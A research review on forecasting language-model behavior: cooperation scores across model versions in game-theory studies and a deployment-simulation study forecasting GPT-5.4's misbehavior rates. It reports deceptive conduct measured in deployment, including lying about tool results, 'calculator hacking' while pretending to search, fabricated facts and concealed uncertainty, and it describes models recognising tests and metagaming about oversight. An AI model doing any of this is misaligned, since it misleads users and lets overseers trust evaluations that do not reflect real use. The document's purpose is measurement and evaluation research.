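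### Why a backtest is easier than a live forecast

Researchers who run a backtest may already know the later results, so they can choose the method that fits those results best. That method then looks more accurate than it is. If six methods all had a true error of 10 points, and chance independently moved each measured error by about 2 points, the lowest measured error would typically be 7.5 points. Pimpale and colleagues reduced this risk by reporting all six results and by using the second-best method, which they chose for practical reasons.

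Knowledge of the past can also influence which methods researchers consider. By 2025, earlier studies had found that S-shaped curves fit benchmark scores well, whereas a forecaster in 2022 might have tried a straight line.

Later information can also enter through the scores. Pimpale and colleagues point out that an Elo rating depends on all the other models in the comparison. An old model's rating looked up today may therefore reflect contests with models that did not exist at the cut-off date. A strict backtest would use ratings saved at that date. Pimpale and colleagues similarly calculated the principal component only from data available up to each cut-off.

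New developments can also make a live forecast wrong. Some of the backtests covered only two months, while the forecasts for January 2026 extended almost a year ahead. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their data came mostly from models that had improved through more pretraining. OpenAI's o1 had recently shown that models could also improve by reasoning for longer before they answer, so the forecasts might underestimate progress. A backtest on older models could not have measured the size of that effect.

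Backtests are still a quick way to reject methods. In the agent study, predicting from compute through Elo had a typical error of almost 20 points, which was enough to reject it. But only live forecasts can show how large the error is for a method that passes the backtest.

### Why success with abilities may not carry over

Nearly all developers want their models to be more accurate, so abilities mostly change in the same direction, but developers disagree about how cooperative a model should be. One company may want a purchasing agent that shares information and accepts fair offers, while another wants one that reveals and concedes nothing. The trend in cooperation rates could therefore change direction as soon as developers' aims do.

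Post-training can cause such a reversal without any change in pretraining. Suppose a developer makes two versions of an agent from the same pretrained model and rewards one for honoring agreements and the other for short-term profit. The first might break 5% of its agreements and the second 40%. A formula based on pretraining compute would give the same forecast for both.

There are hints of this problem even in the ability studies. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained models were already close to the boundary on a knowledge test but well below it on mathematics and instruction following, so post-training matters much more for those two. The old curves also did worst with later models on those two benchmarks. With only six benchmarks, this may be a coincidence, but a real pattern would be worrying for dispositions, which probably depend even more on post-training. Zhang and colleagues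 also condensed the benchmarks into principal components and found that only the first rose clearly with compute.

Researchers can apply a cooperation measure to the new model after post-training, which is an important advantage over these curves. Even if post-training reverses a disposition, the measure still works as long as the model's behavior in the game changes along with its behavior on the job.

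An agent's score in the game and its behavior on the job need not change together. If a developer trains an agent to drive a harder bargain with suppliers, using thousands of simulated purchases and no abstract games, the agent might break more agreements while its game score stays the same. The formulas of Ruan and colleagues probably worked because models that improve on some benchmarks tend to improve on others. Dispositions may not be linked in this way. In the Michigan study, even the six cooperation games did not consistently agree on the direction of the result.

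A holdout by release date can show whether the link between behavior in the game and behavior on the job still holds, but only if the later models differ enough from the earlier ones to test it. If all of them are minor updates, a rule may pass even though it would fail after the next change in post-training. The test group should therefore include models whose developers are known to have changed their post-training substantially, and researchers should report the errors for those models separately.

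## How cooperation scores change between model versions

When a developer updates a model, the old version's cooperation score may no longer apply. The largest body of evidence on this comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), in which 25 models from seven developers played the same 38 games. Several of these models are successive versions of one another.

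### Twenty-five models and 38 games

The games include auctions, bargaining and tests of trust. The cooperation score covers ten of them: four variants of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, and three others about sharing a resource, a restaurant bill or a crowded bar. The score is the share of rounds in which the model makes the cooperative choice. Most games last ten rounds, and the prompt gives the number of rounds and the full history of moves. Affonso labeled the options with neutral letters and shuffled them so that a model's bias toward a letter or position could not affect its score.

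Sixteen models, mostly cheap ones, played against each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. Each combination of model, partner and game had five trials. Nine more expensive "frontier" models played only the fixed strategies, with one trial per combination. Of the 51,906 trials in total, only 7,668 used cooperation games, with 56 to 616 per model.

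| Model line | Cooperation rate by version (number of trials) | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o: 50.3% (439); GPT-4.1: 38.5% (432); GPT-5: 6.3% (414) | Models and fixed strategies |
| OpenAI Nano | GPT-4.1: 15.1% (466); GPT-5: 1.5% (378) | Models and fixed strategies |
| OpenAI full-size | GPT-4.1: 53.7% (68); GPT-5.3: 23.0% (90); GPT-5.4: 48.4% (80) | Fixed strategies |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0: 8.3% (616); 2.5: 28.5% (587); 3: 56.8% (549) | Models and fixed strategies |
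| Google Pro | Gemini 3: 56.2% (61); 3.1: 35.7% (56) | Fixed strategies |
| Anthropic Sonnet | Claude 4.5: 69.0% (87); 4.6: 70.9% (90) | Fixed strategies |
| Anthropic Opus | Claude 4.5: 70.4% (71); 4.6: 71.5% (72) | Fixed strategies |

Affonso summarizes the changes as a fall at OpenAI from 50.3% to 1.5% and a rise at Google from 8.3% to 56.8%, but the OpenAI figures compare a Mini model with a smaller Nano model. From Mini to Mini, the rate fell to 6.3%. The table also shows that OpenAI's full-size models dropped by 31 points and then recovered most of the loss, while Google's Pro line fell by 20 points in its latest update.

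Defection nearly doubled between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, from 49.7% to 93.7% of rounds, which is a drastic change for anyone who chose the old model because it cooperated. Affonso writes that a company making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times more often, but a rate that starts near half can only about double. The 33 is the ratio between the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

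The 25 models scored much more alike in the coordination games, where both players gain by making matching choices, with all scores between 0.62 and 0.85. This fits the earlier suspicion that forecasting methods that work for abilities may fail for dispositions.

Affonso also measured how each model responded to its partner's previous move, and the two drops in the Mini line differed. GPT-4.1 Mini was mainly less forgiving than GPT-4o Mini. Cooperation after a partner's defection fell from 18.3% to 5.6%, while cooperation after a partner's cooperation fell only from 67.2% to 62.9%. GPT-5 Mini also rarely returned cooperation, doing so 10.5% of the time.

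### The last round

In the last round of a game with a known end, nobody can punish a defection. Affonso cites experiments in which 10% to 20% of people still cooperate at that point. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of its 61 matches in round nine and in none in round ten. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell from 47.1% to 1.5%, or one match. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 stayed between 56% and 59%.

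Anthropic's frontier models sustain 57% cooperation in the final round, according to the abstract of Affonso's paper. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an exception, since its cooperation fell from 60.9% to 32.2%. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training may have made cooperation valuable to the models for its own sake, but concedes that they may just not reason backwards from the end of the game.

A company that compares only average cooperation rates can miss a change between versions. Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 69.0% and 70.9%, but in the final round Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 28 of 87 matches and Sonnet 4.6 in 53 of 90. Chance would very rarely produce a final-round difference that large.

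### Predicting a version from the one before

Affonso's figures allow a small test in which we hold out later model versions and forecast their scores from those of earlier ones. We can test the no-change forecast and, where there are at least two earlier versions, a straight-line forecast from their scores. Only the Mini and Flash series have three versions that each faced the same kinds of partners in hundreds of trials.

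| New version | Actual rate | Forecast of no change | Error | Forecast from the trend | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | 50.3% | 11.8 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 38.5% | 32.2 | 26.7% | 20.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 8.3% | 20.2 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 28.5% | 28.3 | 48.7% | 8.1 |

The forecast that a new version will score the same as the old one is wrong by 23 points on average. Always guessing 37%, the average for people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, requires no knowledge of the models and would have been wrong by only 15 points. Any fixed guess between 13% and 54% would also have been more accurate than the old version's score. This is partly luck, because scores fell in one model line and rose in the other, which favors a guess in the middle.

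The trend forecast does better than a forecast of no change on the two versions where we can use it, with errors of about 20 and 8 points against 32 and 28. But it does badly on OpenAI's full-size models. A line through 53.7% for GPT-4.1 and 23.0% for GPT-5.3 gives an impossible −7.7% for GPT-5.4. Even if we round this up to zero, the error is 48 points, compared with 25 for the forecast of no change.

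For Anthropic, the old score would have predicted the new one well, with errors of 1.9 points for Sonnet and 1.1 for Opus. All four of its frontier models scored between 69.0% and 71.5%. The fixed strategies can't fully explain this stability, because GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro faced the same kinds of partners and their scores differed from their predecessors' by more than 20 points. But the Anthropic figures cover only two updates, both from version 4.5 to 4.6, and with so few trials the study could have missed a 10-point change in Sonnet's true rate.

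This illustration uses only a handful of data points and was worked out after every result was known, so we can't use it to estimate the typical error for the next version of any model. It shows that errors of 20 or 30 points happen, and that a company would have had no obvious way to predict from the old scores how Anthropic's next update would differ from Google's.

### Size, partners, reasoning and prompts

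These models differ in size as well as version. GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48.4% of rounds and GPT-5 Mini in only 6.3%. To explain this gap, Affonso suggests that cooperation rises with size within a generation, even though it falls from one generation to the next. The GPT-4.1 family fits this pattern, with 15.1% for Nano, 38.5% for Mini and 53.7% for the full model. But size can't fully explain the differences, because GPT-5.3 cooperated in only 23.0% of rounds despite being in the same group of frontier models as GPT-5.4.

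The larger models also had different partners. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 39.8%, about 30 points below the company's frontier models, and Affonso takes this as a sign that Anthropic's more capable models cooperate more. However, Haiku played against other language models, some of which almost always defect. In the rounds it was responding to, its partners had cooperated 50% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.6. If Haiku responded to each partner move as before but faced Opus's mix of moves, its cooperation rate after the first round would rise from 37% to 51%. Opus's rate is 68%, so the partners could account for nearly half of the gap. The true share is probably smaller, because strategies like tit-for-tat were partly reacting to Opus's own cooperation.

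In Affonso's matches between models, cooperative models cooperated less when they met defectors, and most models cooperated no more with others than with copies of themselves. Affonso ran these matches only for the 16 cheaper models and lists this as a limitation, along with the single trial per combination for the frontier models. With one trial per combination, all nine frontier models should have the same number of cooperation trials, but the numbers range from 56 to 90. Some models must have missed games or opponents that others faced, which could change their averages.

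Reasoning settings could explain part of the Mini line's drop from 38.5% to 6.3%. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models cooperate less than traditional ones in public goods games, and *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found less cooperation in groups with more reasoning models. Affonso's catalog lists GPT-5 Mini as a model without thinking, but *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the reasoning models. The drop may therefore coincide with a change in how the model arrives at its answers.

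Affonso's own comparisons suggest that reasoning matters less. Turning on thinking mode changed Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate from 39.8% to 39.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 28.5% to 26.5%. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated more than its ordinary model, V3 (36.6% against 31.0%).

The prompt can also change cooperation scores, sometimes by a lot. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when the prompt showed one past round, and in 25% when it showed 80. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round at every history length tested. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had models play in English and Vietnamese and found that the language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model.

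Affonso used the same prompt format throughout, so a change of format can't have caused the differences in the table. The differences may still be specific to that format, if the new version responds to it differently from the old one. Affonso also registered tests with cover stories, stated goals and assigned personalities, which would have helped settle this, but did not run them at scale.

The level of the scores depends on the setup. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found no model with a cooperation rate between 20% and 50%, the range typical of people. Twelve of Affonso's 25 models are in that range, but Affonso averages each model's rate over friendly and hostile partners, which tends to produce a middling rate. A company should therefore not compare an old version's score from one study with a new version's score from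 another.

### Other studies of successive versions

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated, with newer models, an experiment that Richard Willis and colleagues published in 2025. Each model wrote 75 complete strategies for the prisoner's dilemma (25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral) instead of choosing moves one at a time. A simulation then started with 12 agents of these three types, and the more successful types replaced the others until only one type was left.

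When the simulation started with four agents of each type, the aggressive type won 4% of the time with strategies by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2% with those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zúñiga Bolívar calls the two models virtually indistinguishable. With OpenAI models, the aggressive type's win rate fell from 14% with ChatGPT-4o to 2% with GPT-5.4 Mini. The newer OpenAI model looks less aggressive here, whereas the Mini line in Affonso's study became less cooperative.

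How stable Claude appears depends on which result one picks. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, the aggressive type won 36% of the time with the old Claude and 12% with the new one. Across the study's 12 combinations of prompt and starting conditions, the aggressive share changed by an average of 9 points for Claude and 11 for OpenAI. Chance alone would produce a change of about 4 points if the older experiment used 100 runs per condition, as Zúñiga Bolívar assumes.

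The old figures come from the earlier paper, so differences between the two experiments may also explain some of the change. Zúñiga Bolívar considered rerunning Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the new setup to settle a question about its sensitivity to random errors, but decided that adding this one test after seeing the results would go against the preregistered design. That decision seems too strict, because a rerun labeled as exploratory would not have violated the preregistration and would have made the comparison between versions much more useful.

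In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), Saponara, Abels and colleagues had eight models play a centipede game. Two players take turns with a pot that starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn. On each turn, a player can either pass or take 75% of the pot, which ends the game and leaves the other player 25%. In one version, the players share the pot equally if nobody takes it. GPT-5.1 passed every time in this version. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took the pot from the third turn on. Reasoning was off for both models, so that setting can't explain the difference.

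Affonso's study also includes centipede games but classifies them as tests of strategic depth. A model scores higher there for taking the pot at once, because that follows the standard game-theoretic solution. Given the same moves, one researcher could report that GPT-5.4 has become less cooperative and another that it has become a better strategist.

Saponara and colleagues also gave the models a comprehension test from the original experiment with people. Most passed more than 97% of the time, but GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and the small Qwen model passed less than 23% of the time. A small model's cooperation score could therefore change between versions because the new version understands the rules better or worse than the old one.

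*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) compares Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with newer reasoning models from the same three companies. In the last round, Claude 4.6 kept cooperating with generous partners, GPT-5.2 reliably defected, and Gemini 3 did either, depending on the conditions. The Claude result matches Affonso's, but the Gemini result matches only partly, because Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in Affonso's final rounds.

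Willis and colleagues claim more broadly that newer models tend to produce worse results for the group when users ask for selfish behavior. But their newer models come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and their older ones from DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral. They are therefore comparing companies as much as generations, which provides little evidence about what happens when one company updates its model.

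OpenAI's models changed substantially between versions in these studies, but the direction of change differed from study to study. Claude was steadier in some tests but not all. An old version's score is therefore a poor substitute for testing the new version, particularly since testing is cheap. In Affonso's study, the 449 trials of Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive model tested, cost about 15 cents each, or around $70 in total.

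Retesting a new version doesn't establish how it will behave in use. None of these studies measured a deployment criterion such as broken agreements, so they can't show whether the relation between score and conduct changed along with the score. GPT-5 Mini's low score may or may not predict poor cooperation in deployment. To find out, researchers would need records of both versions doing the same kind of work.

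## The GPT-5.4 forecasting study: design and results

Researchers need records of how models behave in use to check whether a test predicts that behavior, and the companies that run the models hold most of those records. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, used its ChatGPT records to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after its release. Their study concerns a chatbot's misbehavior in conversations with people, not cooperation between agents, and it involves no games. Unlike the studies of cooperation scores, it has a criterion measured in real use and forecasts that the researchers fixed before they looked at the outcomes.

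### Replaying old conversations

Many safety tests use prompts written or chosen because they are likely to cause failures. Models can fail hundreds of times more often on such prompts than in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues instead had the new model answer ordinary messages that people had already sent to the old one. They call this method deployment simulation, and it has five steps.

First, the researchers drew a random sample of user messages from conversations with GPT-5.2, the previous model in the series. They deleted everything after the sampled message in each conversation and called what remained the prefix.

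Second, GPT-5.4 wrote the next reply, in an environment built to resemble the real ChatGPT. Suppose a user had asked GPT-5.2 about a lease, received an answer, and then asked whether the landlord could keep the deposit. GPT-5.4 would receive the whole exchange, including GPT-5.2's answer, and reply to the question about the deposit.

Third, an automated audit searched the new replies for kinds of misbehavior not yet on the researchers' list. Fourth, the researchers added any new kinds to the list and froze a grader for each category. Each grader was a copy of GPT-5 Thinking, an older OpenAI model, with fixed instructions for recognizing one kind of misbehavior in the final reply. The researchers used the share of replies that a grader flagged as the forecast for its category. They had no coefficients to fit, because they predicted that the real rate would equal the simulated one.

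Fifth, the researchers ran the same graders on about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations from day 7 to day 21 after release (March 12 to 26, 2026). They had registered the forecasts, the time window and the scoring method. They revised the forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes, so the study was outcome-blinded rather than fully prospective.

The researchers also applied the method retrospectively to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, using about 200,000 conversations each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

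### Twenty categories and two baselines

Eleven of the 20 categories cover content that OpenAI does not allow, such as harassment, hate, help with crimes, and replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as misstating what a tool returned, claiming to have finished an unfinished task, or presenting something as true after concluding in private reasoning that it wasn't.

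Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses:

1. The forecasts are more accurate than the previous-rate baseline, which assumes that GPT-5.4 will misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did.
2. The forecasts are more accurate than a baseline derived from OpenAI's usual tests.
3. No new kind of misaligned behavior occurs in about 0.003% or more of conversations.

The usual tests are called Challenging Prompts and consist of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the harassment prompts. In use, it produced harassment in only 0.06% of replies. To turn a test score into a forecast, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category:

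log(real rate) = α × log(failure rate on the test) + β

They fitted the two coefficients to only three earlier models, so the forecasts are fragile. The baseline also covers only 9 of the 11 kinds of disallowed content and none of the deceptive behaviors.

The threshold in the third hypothesis depends on the sample size. A behavior with a true rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and the chance of seeing it fewer than ten times is 0.5%. The researchers assumed that their audit would find any behavior that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds of misbehavior. Under these assumptions, the chance of missing at least one of them is below 5%. The first assumption is more doubtful, because an audit can cover a conversation and still miss a new kind of deception in it.

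### Scoring forecasts of rare events

For the first two hypotheses, the score is the binomial negative log-likelihood, a form of the logarithmic score. If the forecast rate is p and the observed rate is q, the average loss per reply is:

loss = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

A lower loss is better. A forecast of zero would get an infinite loss if the behavior occurred even once. To avoid this, the researchers converted K cases among N replies into a forecast of (K + ½)/(N + 1).

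Harassment shows how the score works. The simulation forecast 36.5 cases per 100,000 replies, the rate for GPT-5.2 was 56.0, and the observed rate for GPT-5.4 was 63.4. Writing b for the baseline, the forecast's loss minus the baseline's loss is:

difference = q ln(b/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − b)/(1 − p)]

= 0.000634 × ln(56.0/36.5) + 0.999366 × ln(0.99944/0.999635)

= 0.000271 − 0.000195

= 0.000076, or 7.6 × 10⁻⁵

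The difference is positive, so the simulation did worse than assuming no change.

The size of the difference depends heavily on how common the behavior is. For rare events, the extra loss from a wrong forecast, compared with a perfect one, is approximately:

extra loss ≈ q × [ln(q/p) − 1 + p/q]

The part in brackets depends only on the ratio of forecast to outcome. When the forecast is half the true rate, the bracketed part equals ln 2 − ½, or 0.19. The same proportional error therefore produces an extra loss of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ for a behavior that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies and about 58 × 10⁻⁵, 30 times as much, for one that occurs 300 times.

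Here are eight of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies. A positive difference in the last column favors the previous-rate baseline.

| Category | Forecast | Previous rate | Observed | Loss difference (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 339.0 | 244.0 | 246.8 | +13.8 |
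| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 | +7.6 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 | −1.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 | −6.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | −97.4 |

Fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking account for about 80% of the sum of the 20 absolute differences. Extremism contributes little, although most people would consider it worse than a needless request for confirmation. Williams and colleagues say that in practice they care more about whether a forecast is off by a large factor, but they chose this score for the registered tests because it matches how the data arise, as counts in a random sample.

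### Results of the registered tests

The simulation had a lower loss than the previous-rate baseline, which assumes no change, in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was higher by 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Williams and colleagues tested the first hypothesis with a sign-flip test. If the two methods were equally good, each category's difference in loss would be equally likely to have the opposite sign. They therefore calculated the average difference for all 1,048,576 ways of assigning signs to the 20 differences. About two-thirds of these averages were at least as favorable to the simulation as the observed one (p = 0.66), so the study provides no evidence that the simulation beats the baseline.

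This result depends a good deal on one category, fabricated facts. Without it, the average difference would have favored the simulation. Excluding the category for lying about tools would instead make the simulation look much worse. Because three categories affect the average so much, the test has little power to detect a moderate advantage, and the result doesn't show that the simulation is useless.

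The simulation had a lower loss than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, and only 24 of the 512 possible sign combinations were at least as favorable (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirming the second hypothesis, because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

Most of the simulation's advantage over the baseline came from three categories in which the baseline's forecasts were far too low. For example, GPT-5.4 passed every challenging prompt about non-violent crime, so the baseline's fitted line gave a forecast of 0.7 cases per 100,000. The simulation's forecast was 12.0, and the observed rate was 11.4. A test built from old failures can become too easy for a new model that still fails in ordinary use. The baseline was more accurate than the simulation on harassment, with an estimate of 47.6.

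The third hypothesis held, in that the audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehavior. The only evidence that the audit would have detected one comes from calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's deployment and found that their audit would have caught this behavior before release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behavior.

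### Predicting the direction of change

A company may not need an exact rate if it only wants to know whether a problem will get better or worse. For each of three releases, Williams and colleagues compared the directions of change that the simulation and Challenging Prompts predicted in the nine categories both covered. They paid particular attention to large changes, in which the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The results for each release are as follows.

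| New model | Simulation, all categories | Challenging Prompts, all categories | Simulation, large changes | Challenging Prompts, large changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (retrospective) | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| GPT-5.2 (retrospective) | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5.4 (outcome-blinded) | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Total | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |

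The simulation was wrong about only one of the large changes, sexual content in GPT-5.2. The real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000, while both methods predicted a fall. Across all 20 categories, including those without challenging prompts, the simulation predicted 84% of the large changes correctly.

The figure of 12 of 13, or 92%, is the study's most widely repeated result. In a forum post announcing the work, Williams and colleagues present it as a finding of the GPT-5.4 study, but nine of the 13 changes come from the retrospective analyses. On GPT-5.4, the two methods were right equally often over all nine categories.

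Extremism also explains part of the gap. No model in the comparison failed any of the challenging prompts on extremism, so the baseline from these existing tests predicted no change three times and was wrong each time. It is fair to count those misses against the baseline, because a test that no model fails can't forecast anything. Without extremism, the simulation's lead on large changes shrinks to 9 of 10 correct against 7 of 10. Across all 24 rows for the other eight categories, the baseline predicted direction almost as well as the simulation, with 16 correct against 17.

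A company also can't know before release which categories will change by a factor of 1.5 or more. Selecting them afterwards is a fair way to find out where a method works, but it puts the previous-rate baseline at a disadvantage, because that baseline was off by at least that factor in every selected category. On GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed this much, but in only three of the nine that changed less. The registered hypotheses covered all categories together.

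OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, describes the method as substantially better than both baselines on the categories with large changes. Neither it nor The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* mentions the failed test over all categories, so a reader of either article would reasonably conclude that the simulation outperformed every method it was compared with.

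When the simulation predicted the right direction, it often underestimated the size of the change. It underestimated all eight large increases in the published table. Hate rose by a factor of 3.3 in GPT-5.1 but 1.7 in the simulation, and sexual content involving minors rose by a factor of 3.9 but 1.5 in the simulation. Some underestimation is expected, because chance exaggerates some of the changes selected for being large. The pattern would still worry a company that uses the forecasts to decide whether an increase is tolerable.

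### A high correlation and a failed comparison

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates, on a log scale, over 60 pairs (20 categories for each of three releases). This seems inconsistent with the forecasts' failure to beat the assumption of no change.

This is because some categories are far more common than others. GPT-5.4's observed rates ranged from 2.2 per 100,000 for stating that it was being evaluated to 322.3 per 100,000 for fabricating facts, a factor of almost 150. Most categories' rates changed by much less than that between versions. Any forecast that predicts high rates for the common behaviors and low rates for the rare ones will therefore correlate strongly with the outcomes, even if it doesn't predict how the new model differs from the previous one.

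The previous rates do this. The published figures for GPT-5.4 give a correlation between forecast and observed rates of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous rates. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 for all three releases, meaning that a true rate of 10 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. On GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation and the previous rates both had a median error of about 1.5.

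The correlation also does not measure systematic underestimation. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were on average about a third below the observed rates (using the geometric mean), while the previous rates were about 14% below.

The simulation measures something real, since it produced roughly the right rates from GPT-5.4's own replies without using GPT-5.2's rates. But OpenAI already knew GPT-5.2's rates, so most of what the correlation reflects was not new information.

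Lying about tools is the clearest case in which the simulation added information. GPT-5.2 did it 65 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a rate of 198.2 for GPT-5.4, and the observed rate was 206.8. A forecast that assumed no change would have missed this tripling. The simulation also correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would mention being evaluated much less often than its predecessor. The previous rate was 10.3, the forecast was 2.7, and the observed rate was 2.2. An entirely new behavior, such as calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, has no useful previous rate to base a forecast on.

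### Where the errors came from

Calculator hacking also produced the study's worst forecast. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Predicting no change would have been off by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues write that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people send the new model different messages. To separate the two causes, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own deployment. This gives three comparisons:

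- The second simulation against the real GPT-5.4 rate shows the error from the environment, since the messages come from the same traffic.
- The first simulation against the second shows the error from changed traffic, since the model and the environment are the same.
- The first simulation against the real rate shows the full error.

The third error is the product of the first two. If the environment halves a rate and the change in traffic doubles it, the errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right by accident.

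The environment caused most of the largest errors. The researchers say that with a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have accounted for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. They suspect the main cause was that they used different software from the one that produces replies in ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this. This is encouraging because software is easier to change than users' habits, but only forecasts for later models can show whether the fix works.

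OpenAI could have noticed part of the problem before GPT-5.4 came out. In the simulation, GPT-5.2 produced harassment at a rate of 37.6 per 100,000, while its real rate was 56.0. The simulation was evidently missing about a third of the cases. A simple correction is to take only the change from the simulation and apply it to the old model's real rate:

56.0 × (36.5 / 37.6) = 54.4

The corrected forecast is much closer to the observed 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5, though still slightly worse than assuming no change. Across the nine categories with published figures for both simulated rates, the same correction would have roughly tripled the simulation's total advantage over the previous-rate baseline. The correction is similar to recalibrating an old medical risk model, and researchers would likewise have to test it on another release.

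Changes in traffic had a smaller but not negligible effect. The GPT-5.2 conversations dated from December 11 to January 31, so even the latest were almost six weeks older than the first outcomes. In the typical category, misbehavior rates varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models. OpenAI changes its models' standing instructions during a deployment, which may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues conclude that they should probably have used only the most recent conversations.

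### Agents that use tools

Software agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on things outside the conversation. An agent may take hundreds of steps in one task, such as reading and editing files, running programs and sending network requests. The researchers can't let an unreleased model repeat these steps on live systems, since it might do the damage they are trying to forecast. They also can't easily rebuild the files and services as they were when the task was first run.

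Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. An AI judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. When the simulating model had no extra information, the judge picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the model had access to the original task, a copy of the code from the date of the task, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network services. A judge that couldn't tell the two apart would pick the simulated one 50% of the time.

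The researchers had adjusted the prompts for both the imitation and the judge over eight rounds, so a new judge might do better. Even a convincing imitation can produce the wrong rate of misbehavior. OpenAI reports that simulated and real rates for GPT-5.4 were just about within the margins of error. The paper also includes forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, but no outcomes to compare them with.

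### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, threatens the validity of any behavioral measure. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score won't apply to its later use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of behavioral tests of alignment.

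Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and classified it as ordinary use or a test. A monitor checked whether the model's private reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment. A second monitor looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how the model is being overseen or graded. Williams and colleagues give the following shares.

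| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use of ChatGPT | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (software problems) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics competition) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

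On two private OpenAI tests, the model also classified 98.9% and 99.5% of the conversations as tests. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model would presumably recognize a prisoner's dilemma with numbered rounds and a payoff table just as easily. This is a serious concern for measures of cooperation, since the model may have learned how people expect it to play.

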